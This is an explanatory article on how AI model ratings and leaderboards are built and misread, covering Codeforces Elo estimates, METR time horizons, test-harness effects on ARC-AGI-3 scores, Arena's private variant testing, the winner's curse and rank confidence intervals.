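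Codeforces is a website where people solve programming problems in timed contests. It rates them with a version of the chess rating system adapted to contests with hundreds of entrants. AI developers often report a Codeforces rating for their models. The comparison with people is more direct than in chess because the models attempt the same problems as human contestants. But they usually do so after the contest has ended, so someone has to estimate the rating they would have earned.

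*When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong et al., 2026) describes the usual way to give a model a human rating. The tester inserts the model's result into a contest's final standings, then uses the participants' ratings to find what rating a player would need to be expected to finish in that position. Suppose 100 people took part, all rated 1500, and 24 of them finished ahead of the model. A player rated 1700 has a 76% chance of beating each of them, so about 24 should finish ahead of that player. The model's estimated rating is therefore 1700.

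The position depends on the number of problems solved, but Codeforces also penalises slow solutions and wrong attempts made before the right one. If a model produces several answers to a problem after the contest, the tester has to decide which one to "submit" first.

In their February 2026 study, Zheng and colleagues measured how much such decisions matter. They collected 260 problems from 37 contests held in 2025. Codeforces keeps its official tests private, so they had AI models write new test inputs and used the official solutions to find the right outputs. They tested five models on eight of the contests, two from each of the site's four divisions, which range from Division 1 (hardest) to Division 4 (easiest).

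| What the researchers changed | Shift for DeepSeek v3.1 | Largest shift for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the same answers in one contest | Up to 236 points | 394 points |
| Division of the contests | 1,122 points | 1,122 points |
| Repeated runs, averaged over eight contests | 215 points | 349 points |

The first row shows the worst-case difference between submitting a correct answer first and submitting all the failures first. On average, the order changed DeepSeek's rating by 17 points when the model gave three answers per problem and by 70 when it gave nine.

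The effect of the division is harder to dismiss. DeepSeek averaged 2,070 in Division 2 but only 948 in Division 4, where a person rated 2,070 would expect to finish near the top. One possible reason is that the researchers submitted failures first in this part of the study, which could hurt its rating in an easy contest where many people solve nearly everything. Luck probably contributed too, since the two Division 2 contests gave ratings of 2,242 and 1,898.

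A single problem can also change a model's estimated rating a lot. In one Division 1 contest, DeepSeek's estimated rating differed by 1,348 points between a run in which it solved one problem and a run in which it solved none.

Published ratings have moved by similar amounts. DeepSeek-R1 had a rating of 2,029 in its developer's first report and 1,530 in a later one, for what Zheng and colleagues describe as the same version. Between two contestants, a gap that large would mean that the higher-rated one finishes ahead about 95% of the time. The lower rating also drops the model two Codeforces titles, from "Candidate Master" to "Specialist".

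Ratings from one careful test can still support a comparison between models. Kimi K2 scored between 1,919 and 1,948 on its three runs, and DeepSeek v3.1 never averaged more than 1,580, so Kimi K2 was clearly better on those eight contests. Zheng and colleagues recommend this kind of test, with the same contests, a fixed order of submission and several runs. A rating from a press release that gives none of these details is weak evidence that a model programs as well as people with the same rating.

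### IQ scores

An IQ score shows where a person stands relative to others of the same age. Test makers give the test to a large sample of people chosen to represent the public in each age group, a process called norming. They then convert the raw scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. An IQ of 130 means someone did better than about 98% of people their age.

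Anyone can give a model an IQ test and use the test's tables to state correctly how many people would have scored lower. Calling the result the model's IQ also assumes that the test measures the same thing in a model as in a person. An hour of puzzles can reveal something about a person's wider abilities because people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. Some tests, for example, ask people to repeat a string of digits from memory, and most adults manage about seven. A model can repeat a thousand because the digits are still in its input, which isn't evidence of exceptional intelligence. The model may also have been trained on the questions, and a person who had seen them beforehand would be disqualified.

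Norming also limits how high a score can usefully go. In a sample of 2,000 people, only about three should have an IQ above 145, so the test makers have almost no data for telling 150 from 170.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is not based on a human sample, although Epoch compares it to an IQ test. A reader who mistook GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 for an IQ would rank the model above all but a few people in a million.

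### Whose performance is the human baseline?

Many charts of AI progress have a horizontal line marked "human baseline" or "human level". The line is usually based on far fewer people than an IQ test's norms are, and its height depends on whom the researchers tested, what they paid them, how much time they gave them and how they combined the results. Suppose nine people score 60% on a test and a tenth scores 95%. A model that scores 80% is "above human level" if the line marks their average, 63.5%, but "below human level" if it marks the best score.

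Epoch AI compared models with two human standards when it tested them on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. A headline could use either result to compare models with humans. A chart is much easier to interpret if its label names the human group, as GDPval does by comparing models with experienced professionals in each occupation.

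### How METR turns success into hours

METR, the research organisation behind the time horizon, sets its human baseline by how long people take to complete tasks. Most of its tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation hires skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

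Each model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes people time t. A stronger model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses one half. For example, a model whose odds of success halve with every doubling of task length might have these results:

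| Time the task takes a person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 2 hours | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

Its 50% horizon is four hours, and its 80% horizon is one hour.

METR puts GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about 5 hours for Opus 4.5. Cotra, who works at METR, warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so that more than twelvefold range covers roughly two years of progress.

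The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 could already do most of the tasks, and few were long enough to show where it would start to fail. The lengths of those few were also uncertain, because METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of 31 long tasks in its January update of the task set. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to the chart in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

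The mix of tasks also affects the result. METR (2026) estimates that it often makes the result uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The January update changed both the tasks and the testing software. It lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, although the models had not changed.

In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new test has tasks that are much longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

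### Four hours of whose time?

METR's page corrects several common misreadings of time horizons that could mislead a manager who gives the model in the table above a four-hour task and leaves for a four-hour meeting. The phrase "four-hour horizon" might lead the manager to expect the agent to work steadily until the meeting ends and then hand over a finished job.

A four-hour time horizon refers to tasks that would take a person four hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent might finish such a task within an hour. The time horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long it can run.

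The work also has only an even chance of being right, and the manager may have to spend time checking it. Running the agent again won't necessarily help. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A second attempt would be useful only for tasks in the mixed group.

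The people METR timed had never seen the projects before, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. If a bug takes a newcomer four hours and one of the project's regular programmers one hour, a model that fixes such bugs half the time has a four-hour horizon by METR's method. It would have a one-hour horizon if METR had timed the regular programmer.

The manager could instead leave four separate one-hour tasks. The model would have an 80% chance of getting each one right but, if the results are independent, only a 41% chance of getting all four right. METR would still count this as a one-hour task done four times, because the tasks don't depend on each other. Completing more of them wouldn't give the model a longer time horizon.

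METR's tasks also come with clear instructions, and a computer can usually check the answer. Most jobs involve other people and have goals that are harder to define. For these reasons, METR says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs.

### Is each doubling the same size?

METR fits its curve on the assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. They replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve whose shape they estimated from the data.

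The fitted curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For AI models, tasks that take people half an hour were barely harder than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The new curve predicted results on unseen tasks better by all 12 of the researchers' measures. For most individual models, the improvement was too small to establish, but the combined evidence was stronger.

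This is a serious criticism of the unit, since multiplying human time by the same factor does not always raise difficulty by the same amount, but it matters less for the chart's overall shape. Nguyen and Fithian calculated each model's ability without converting it to hours, and after rescaling, those values matched METR's horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore show ability well but have slightly wrong hours on its axis. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons grew exponentially, but they see no reason to expect the same relationship between time and difficulty for tasks longer than a day.

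Errors in the human times have a similar effect. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) points out that METR averages only the successful human attempts. If three people finish a task in two hours and a fourth gives up, the task still counts as a two-hour task. Accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

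The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task took people twice as long as METR thought, every horizon would double, but the time between doublings would stay the same. The doubling time is therefore more reliable than an individual model's horizon, such as 12 hours. It would be less reliable if METR had used more skilled testers for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler had no data to check.

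### Testing the hours at work

An advantage of a human unit over an arbitrary index is that people can test it on tasks outside the benchmark. If a model has a four-hour horizon and the unit carries over, the model should complete about half of the four-hour software tasks in an ordinary office. A score of 53 on the Intelligence Index implies no particular success rate there. The index may still be related to success at work, but someone would have to collect data to find out what a 53 corresponds to. Epoch's index has the same limitation. Nguyen and Fithian note that leaving out a human unit lets Epoch combine many more benchmarks but makes the resulting number harder to interpret.

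A second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), on how the company's own researchers use agents, provided data for such a test in November 2026. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Success varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% for checking on training runs to about 25% for complex code for inference (running a trained model). A task's length is therefore not enough to predict whether an agent can do it.

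In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) used these figures to argue that METR-style forecasts are badly wrong. Naam compared 80% horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed four times out of five. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for matching models and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolated horizon for the best models on 1 September was 26.7 hours. By Naam's ratios, OpenAI's internal horizon was about 12 minutes.

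Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation. The 26.7-hour figure comes from converting scores on Epoch's index into task lengths, not from METR's own measurements, and it is well above the 16 hours at which METR's warning starts. The 80% threshold is also hard to meet in a real workplace. If 15% of the requests in an office are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. METR's tasks contain far fewer such requests, because people have completed most of them.

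A 33-fold gap is still much larger than the two- to threefold errors that other analysts found within METR's own data. It suggests that hours on tidy, automatically checked tasks poorly predict hours on everyday research, even inside an AI company. METR acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across fields.

OpenAI's "research intern" is harder to test than METR's hours because its definition doesn't include a success rate. The 46% figure doesn't contradict the claim about tasks of a few days, because it measures unaided work, while the intern works under human direction. But a manager deciding how much to delegate would learn more from that figure.

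## Which system does a row describe, and how firm is its rank?

In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was both second and sixth on Arena's text board. The second-place row, with 1,505 points, was for the model on its "High" reasoning setting, and the sixth-place row, with 1,498, had no setting in its name. Claude Opus 4.7 also appeared twice in the table that IT之家 published that week, in fourth and seventh place, so two models filled four of the first seven rows.

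### What the name on a row includes

A row describes a model running in a particular way. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, calls each entry on an agent leaderboard a configuration, which includes the underlying model, its tools and prompts, its stopping rule, and its budget. The top-ranked configuration doesn't necessarily contain the best model, because good tools can make up for a weaker model.

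Names in Arena's changelog give some of these details:

| Part of the name | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | gpt-6-astra-max, grok-4.7-xhigh | How much the model reasons before it answers |
| Test software | gpt-5.6-sol-xhigh (codex-harness) | The program through which the model works |
| Date | qwen3.7-max-20260517 | Which version of the model |
| Preview | hy4-preview | A version from before the final release |

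A row's name can also omit the model's reasoning effort or host. In July 2026, Arena renamed Kimi K3 on its agent board to "Kimi K3 (Max)" to show how much reasoning effort the model was using. In August, it changed the scores of two Cosmos3 image models to reflect the models' native service instead of fal.ai, an outside host, but left their names the same.

A row can also have a "preliminary" tag, as Gemini 3.8 Flash on "High" still did in IT之家's report. The tag can't simply mean that a model has few votes, because Gemini 3.8 Flash had 5,125, while Claude Fable 5.1, which joined the board on the same day, had 2,906 and no tag.

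An older rule may explain the "preliminary" label. In its May 2025 policy, LMArena (2025) said it would mark a model's score as "provisional" if the company had tested more than 10 models in parallel before release, and would keep that label until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes. If "preliminary" works similarly, it is partly a warning about how the company chose the model.

### One model at 63% and 99.9%

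The software used to run a test can affect a score more than the choice of model does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from ARC Prize, which makes the test. The model scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

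ARC Prize had published a more detailed comparison for the previous version, GPT-6 Astra. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write for itself. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. These are some of the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
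|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

GPT-6 Astra did better with the adapted setup at no reasoning effort than with the standard setup at maximum effort. The adapted runs also cost less at every effort level.

ARC Prize now reports both scores because they measure different things. The standard setup compares all companies' models under the same conditions. The adapted one measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it, which is closer to what a customer using those features would get. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* similarly distinguishes ARC's deliberately generic software from the software that commercial developers tune for each model.

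Comparing scores from the two setups can mislead readers. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of all the models it has tested, lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, without naming the setup. On the standard setup, the only one ARC Prize reported before GPT-6, the score rose from about 8% to 63%. Most of the increase therefore came without the adapted software, which was needed only for the last 37 points. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* ("harness" is the usual word for test software) overstates the software's role.

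The same table lists GPT-6.2's 100% in a single row for two models, Astra and Sol, so a reader can't tell whether both reached that score.

### One try or every try

A model can also have two scores because a test can either give it one try at each question or require it to be right on every one of several tries.

The second score can be much lower for the same model. A model with a 97% chance of being right on each independent try will be right on five tries in a row only 86% of the time.

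Repeated attempts can also raise a model's score. On tau2-bench, a test of customer service agents, Huang found that scores rose by 17.7 to 20.4 points when a task counted as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. That score may matter to a programmer who can check each attempt automatically, but a company whose agent talks to customers gets only one attempt at each conversation and would rather know how often the agent succeeds on every attempt at a task.

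### Private tests before a public score

Before a launch, a company often has to choose among several candidate versions of a model. Arena lets companies test unreleased versions on its site under anonymous labels. It gives them the results privately and publishes scores only for models that the public can use.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argue that this gave a few large companies an unfair advantage. They combined several sources covering about 2 million Arena comparisons, 243 models and 42 providers. The paper discloses that many of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the board.

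Between January and March 2025, researchers found 27 private model variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard. Another 16 on the image leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. The researchers found none from academic labs and concluded that only some companies knew they could test many versions at once.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as there was room for. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as it had tested for xAI or OpenAI. This weakens the charge of favouritism, but the policy still helps companies that can afford to build dozens of variants the most.

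An earlier reply said that the policy prevented companies from reporting only their highest score, because the site publishes only the score of the model they release. Willison objected that a company can still look at all its private scores and release the variant with the highest one.

#### Llama 4

Meta's 27 variants came just before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. One of those models, Maverick, quickly reached second place on Arena, which confused users who didn't find it that good. A press article from the time, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, cites a possible explanation from the news site TechCrunch, that the version on Arena was slightly different from the one users had and "optimized for conversationality".

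If so, the second place was a real result for a different model. Arena visitors did prefer that model's answers, but developers who chose Maverick because of its rank would not have received it, and more votes could not have corrected the mismatch.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose ten equally good models take a test of 500 questions, and each would get 70% in the long run. Luck will typically move each score about 2 points up or down. If their luck is independent, the highest of the ten scores will be about 73% on average, 3 points above any model's long-run score. The top score is too high because we picked it for being high, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

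Singh and colleagues submitted the same model to Arena twice under different labels. One copy of Aya Vision 8B scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the difference was ordinary noise because the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. That is correct, but a company that could publish only the better copy would gain 17 points and several places from that noise without improving the model.

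#### How large is the effect?

Singh and colleagues and LMArena give very different estimates of how much a company gains by testing many variants and keeping the best. Singh and colleagues simulated this and report two inconsistent gains, about 100 points for 10 variants and about 50 points for 20. LMArena estimates a gain of around 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each.

LMArena's figure is about what luck alone would produce. With 3,000 votes, a model's score is typically about 6 points off its long-run value. The best of 50 identical copies would score about 14 points too high, or somewhat less if many votes are ties. This excess shrinks as votes come in after release, because those votes weren't used to select the model. Another 3,000 votes would halve it, and another 27,000 would reduce it to less than 2 points.

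The larger figures depend on how much the variants' true scores differ. LMArena points out that Singh and colleagues chose that spread. If 20 variants had true scores that typically differed from their average by 25 points, the best would be nearly 50 points above the average. New votes wouldn't remove this gain, because voters do prefer that variant.

LMArena sees testing many variants as a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. It does help people who want what Arena's voters want. But a company that chooses among 27 variants by their Arena scores is likely to pick one that suits Arena particularly well. If so, that variant's Arena lead over a rival that tested only one version will overstate its lead on other work.

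Singh and colleagues also compared two different release candidates of Aya Vision 32B. The candidates scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models ranked between them. This is only one pair, but it suggests that real differences between candidates can easily matter more than luck.

### Who gets the data, and who stays on the board

Every comparison gives a company an example of what Arena's users ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. LMArena disputed an earlier version of the 8.9% figure, saying that open models received 40.9%. The estimated shares of the two open groups add up to 38.6%, so most of the dispute is about which models to call open.

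Part of the imbalance comes from how often the site shows each model. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of the comparisons in the sample, while the highest figure for a model from Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Its May 2025 policy gave a new model five times the normal weight until it had 3,000 votes, and gave the top ten models three times the normal weight. A company that releases many strong models would therefore collect far more data than one that releases few.

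The data is useful because some questions recur. In a sample of prompts sent to Cohere's models, 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model on the same amount of data, with different shares of it from Arena:

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
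|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model improved a lot on Arena-Hard, whose prompts come from Arena's users, but not at all on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. This is fairly good evidence that a model can learn to do well on Arena's kind of question without becoming more capable in general.

Singh and colleagues describe the rise of 26.4 percentage points, from 23.5%, as a 112% gain. LMArena objected that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge and 500 fixed prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that Arena scores would rise by 112%. The objection is fair, and nobody tested how much the extra training would have affected human votes.

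#### Models that quietly left

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. This happened to 80% of proprietary models, 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones.

Retiring a model from a leaderboard can distort the ranks of the models that remain. In a simulation, four models faced each other on two kinds of task. Model B, for example, beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. The first thousand comparisons were mostly on the first kind of task, and the second thousand shifted towards the second kind. When D left halfway through, the final order changed, and B ranked higher than it should have because it had faced D mainly on tasks that suited B. The researchers chose these numbers to show that such a reversal is possible, so the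 simulation doesn't measure how often it has happened on Arena.

In a May 2025 policy, LMArena promised to publish a list of retired models from June and to release all the votes behind the leaderboard from July. It didn't adopt a requirement to publish every variant's score or a limit on how many variants a company could test at once, the two changes that would have dealt most directly with selection. Singh and colleagues had suggested a limit of three.

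### The winner's curse on fixed tests

Selection also inflates the top score even when nobody withholds results. On a leaderboard of 173 models, the highest score probably reflects luck as well as ability.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues estimated the size of this effect in *SOTA or Luck?* (November 2026; "SOTA" means "state of the art"). Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a test with 500 software engineering tasks. They drew 268 of the tasks at random, with repeats allowed, ranked the models on that sample, and measured how much the winner's score exceeded its score on the full test. They averaged this excess over 5,000 such samples, then scaled it down to allow for the smaller sample size.

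Two models shared first place with 79.2%. The researchers estimate that this was 0.9 points too high, which gives an adjusted score of 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and 7 of those gains were smaller than the estimated error. A half-point record on this test is therefore weak evidence that the new leader is better than the previous one.

Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven. To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each test's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

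The correction applies to whichever model comes first, and can't measure how lucky a particular model was. It also treats the tasks as a random sample of some larger set, and can't detect whether training on the test raised a score. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

### Raw rank and rank spread

Arena's tables give each model a raw rank and a rank spread. The raw rank is the model's position when Arena sorts the models by score, and no two models share one. The rank spread is the range from the best to the worst rank the model could hold, given all the models' confidence intervals.

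A model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own. The table below gives both ranks for five rows of the text board for the week of 31 August to 6 September 2026. The true worst ranks may be lower on the board than shown, because IT之家 lists only 13 of the rows.

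| Model and raw rank | Score | Interval | Best rank | Worst rank, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (1st) | 1,507 ± 5 | 1,502–1,512 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 Max (3rd) | 1,504 ± 11 | 1,493–1,515 | 1 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (6th) | 1,498 ± 3 | 1,495–1,501 | 2 | 10 |
| Kimi K3 Max (12th) | 1,489 ± 5 | 1,484–1,494 | 5 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8 Max (22nd) | 1,480 ± 6 | 1,474–1,486 | 10 or 11 | 22 |

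Claude Fable 5.1 had the widest interval of the five because it had only 2,906 votes. Its true rank could have been anywhere from first to outside the top ten. Third place was the best single guess, but a headline saying it had entered the top three would have been premature.

#### What "tied" means

Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. By that rule, Claude Fable 5 was tied with Kimi K3, because both could have been fifth or sixth. Yet the bottom of Fable 5's score interval is 8 points above the top of Kimi K3's. Their rank spreads still overlap because they rest on incompatible assumptions. Fable 5 drops to sixth only if its rivals score at the top of their intervals, while Kimi K3 rises to fifth only if its rivals score at the bottom of theirs. Rank spread is a cautious guide to a model's place in the whole table but a poor way to compare two models.

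Ties of this kind are not transitive either, so the group "tied for first" has no natural boundary. Kimi K3 was tied with both Fable 5 and Qwen3.8, but those two were not tied with each other, unless at least four models missing from IT之家's list had margins wide enough to reach Fable 5's interval.

Xu and colleagues divide models into tiers by starting at the top and adding models for as long as all of them could share at least one rank. On SWE-bench Verified, this puts 13 of the 173 models in the leading tier. The two leaders each had only about a 30% chance of coming first in a resample, and the model in third place had 26%. The 500 tasks support calling a model "one of the leading 13" much better than they support calling it "number one".

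### Overlapping intervals are not a test

Many readers, and sometimes LMArena itself, treat two models as tied if their confidence intervals overlap. This is too strict a test of whether they differ. The two rows for Claude Opus 4.6 had scores of 1,505 ± 4 and 1,498 ± 3. The intervals meet at 1,501, so the two rows count as tied under this rule.

The right comparison uses the margin on the difference, which is the square root of 4² + 3², or 5 points, if the errors are independent. The gap was 7 points, so the votes do favour the "High" setting. Adding the two margins would give 7, but that assumes both scores are wrong by the full amount in opposite directions, which is unlikely. Similarly, the intervals for the two versions of Aya Vision 32B overlap, but the 38-point gap between the versions is probably more than chance.

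Arena could calculate the margin of error on the gap between two models' scores more exactly, because it has the votes and knows how the errors in the scores are related. A reader with only the published margins has to assume that those errors are independent.

Readers also commonly make the opposite mistake of treating a chance gap as a real difference. Someone who compares many pairs will find a few large gaps by luck. Huang compared the ten highest entries on SWE-bench Verified, which make 45 pairs, and checked which differences were both statistically clear and at least 2 points. Five pairs passed, 39 were too close or too uncertain to call, and the result for the remaining pair depended on how much weight each software project received. After a correction for testing all 45 pairs at once, none of the differences was statistically clear.

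### A handful of votes

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) tested how firm ranks are by estimating how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removing the most influential votes, and fitting the ratings again. They built on earlier work by another Huang and co-authors, who had shown that removing a small number of comparisons can change the top ranks.

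In a set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models, removing 5 votes changed which model came first. Reversing 3 votes or adding 9 also changed it. First place was firmer on other boards. Changing it required removing 50 of 29,849 votes on a board about images, and 179 of 10,501 on one about building websites.

Removing five of the 57,477 votes could swap the first two models mostly because their scores were very close. The average model in that set had about 1,800 votes, and removing one vote would shift such a model's score by a few tenths of a point. Five well-chosen removals can therefore overturn a lead of a point or two, which was already too small to trust given the confidence intervals. Random changes to the votes hardly affected the overall order. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter test on two neighbouring models at a chosen point in each ranking. The lower model had to overtake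 the higher one by enough that its whole confidence interval lay above the other's. On average, this took about 13 times as many changes as swapping their order.

The result is more worrying as a warning about cheating. When the top scores are close, someone may need only a few fake votes to put a particular model first, and a few are harder to detect than many. LMArena's 2025 policy lists defences including bot protection and a daily limit on votes from each IP address. A confidence interval doesn't protect against fake votes, because the calculation treats them like any others.

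### Better intervals for ranks

Two papers from 2026 propose calculating the uncertainty of a rank directly. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, test each pair of models and count how many are clearly better or worse than each model. If 2 models in a table of 15 are clearly better than model A and 9 are clearly worse, A's rank is between 3 and 6. The method requires stronger evidence when there are more pairs to test, so that a few chance differences don't narrow the interval.

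A simpler approach is to resample the data many times and record each model's rank each time. Neuhof and Benjamini found that this fails when some models are exactly equal. Intervals meant to contain all of a model's possible true ranks did so only about 66% of the time, compared with 98% for the pairwise tests. Exact equality is rare, but near-equality is common at the top of a leaderboard, where people care most about rank.

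The width of even a valid interval depends on what researchers count as one piece of evidence. A second paper, *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), used results from 15 models on the MMLU exam, covering 57 subjects with 100 questions each and 100 wordings of every question. When the researchers treated all 570,000 answers per model as separate evidence, every model had a clear rank. When they treated each subject as one piece of evidence, the intervals widened and overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth.

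Both calculations used the same scores. The narrow intervals describe how the models rank on these particular questions, while the wide ones allow for an exam with other subjects, which is what someone needs when choosing a model for a field the exam doesn't cover. Neuhof and Benjamini also suggest ignoring differences too small to matter, such as 2 percentage points, since with enough data even these become statistically significant.

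Arena's intervals are similarly narrow in what they cover. The margin of 5 points on Claude Fable 5's score allows for luck in which votes came in, but not for a company's choice among private variants, differences between the version on the site and the one on sale, a different mix of prompts, or changes in how people judge answers. A developer who picked Kimi K3 from the September table would have seen a margin of 5 points for the "Max" setting, but nothing about how the model does on a cheaper one.

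## What do readers conclude from leaderboards, and how do we know?

Researchers can interview or survey people to learn what they think they understand about a leaderboard, or look at bets and press releases to see how they use its scores in public. To establish that a label caused someone to misread a number, researchers have to run an experiment that shows different groups the same result in different forms.

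### What people say

For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists, five of them doctoral students, for 30 to 45 minutes each. They found that all eight distrusted leaderboards but still used them as rough guides. One participant compared a ranking to "a prior to somehow limit my search space", meaning a first guess that narrows down the models worth trying.

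The finding is weaker than it sounds, because five of the eight participants had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study. The researchers identified sceptical use of leaderboards as a theme in six interviews, and using them to filter models in only three. Seven participants said they chose models mainly on the advice of colleagues and other people they trusted. Those people may have got their opinions from a leaderboard, so a ranking could influence someone who has never seen it, but researchers can't trace that through interviews.

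All eight participants preferred leaderboards based on human votes to those based on fixed tests. The interviewer had shown them examples of both, so some of them may have formed this preference during the interview. One participant trusted the voting sites more "because it's actually the user prompt". Another didn't understand what it meant for a model to score 68% or 72% on the MMLU exam, although a percentage correct is easier to interpret than a gap between Arena scores. The participants seem to have liked how the votes are collected, which is easy to picture, but this doesn't show that they could interpret the resulting scores.

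In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted 135,634 Arena votes from 2025 by topic and built an interface that ranks models on whichever topics the user selects. No Claude model was in the top 20 overall, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. Programming and AI topics made up about 30% of the prompts, so the overall ranking is more useful to software developers than to history teachers.

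Ten people with experience of developing or evaluating AI models then used the interface to choose one of ten models for a particular job, such as a tutoring chatbot. One had considered Claude Opus the best model but found that Gemini Pro did better on the selected topics. Another ignored Kimi's 100% win rate in a maths education category because there were so few votes. A third, choosing a model for maths students, gave little weight to MiniMax's poor record at comparing decimals because students could probably do that themselves.

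These people read the rankings carefully, but the study had no control group, so we don't know whether they would have been less careful with Arena's ordinary table. Choosing topics also introduces a new source of error. With dozens of models and 53 mid-sized topics, most models will do unusually well on some topic by luck, and someone who favours a model can look for a topic where it wins. Jung and colleagues warn that users may build rankings that reflect narrow aims or their organisation's biases.

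#### Feeling sure is not understanding

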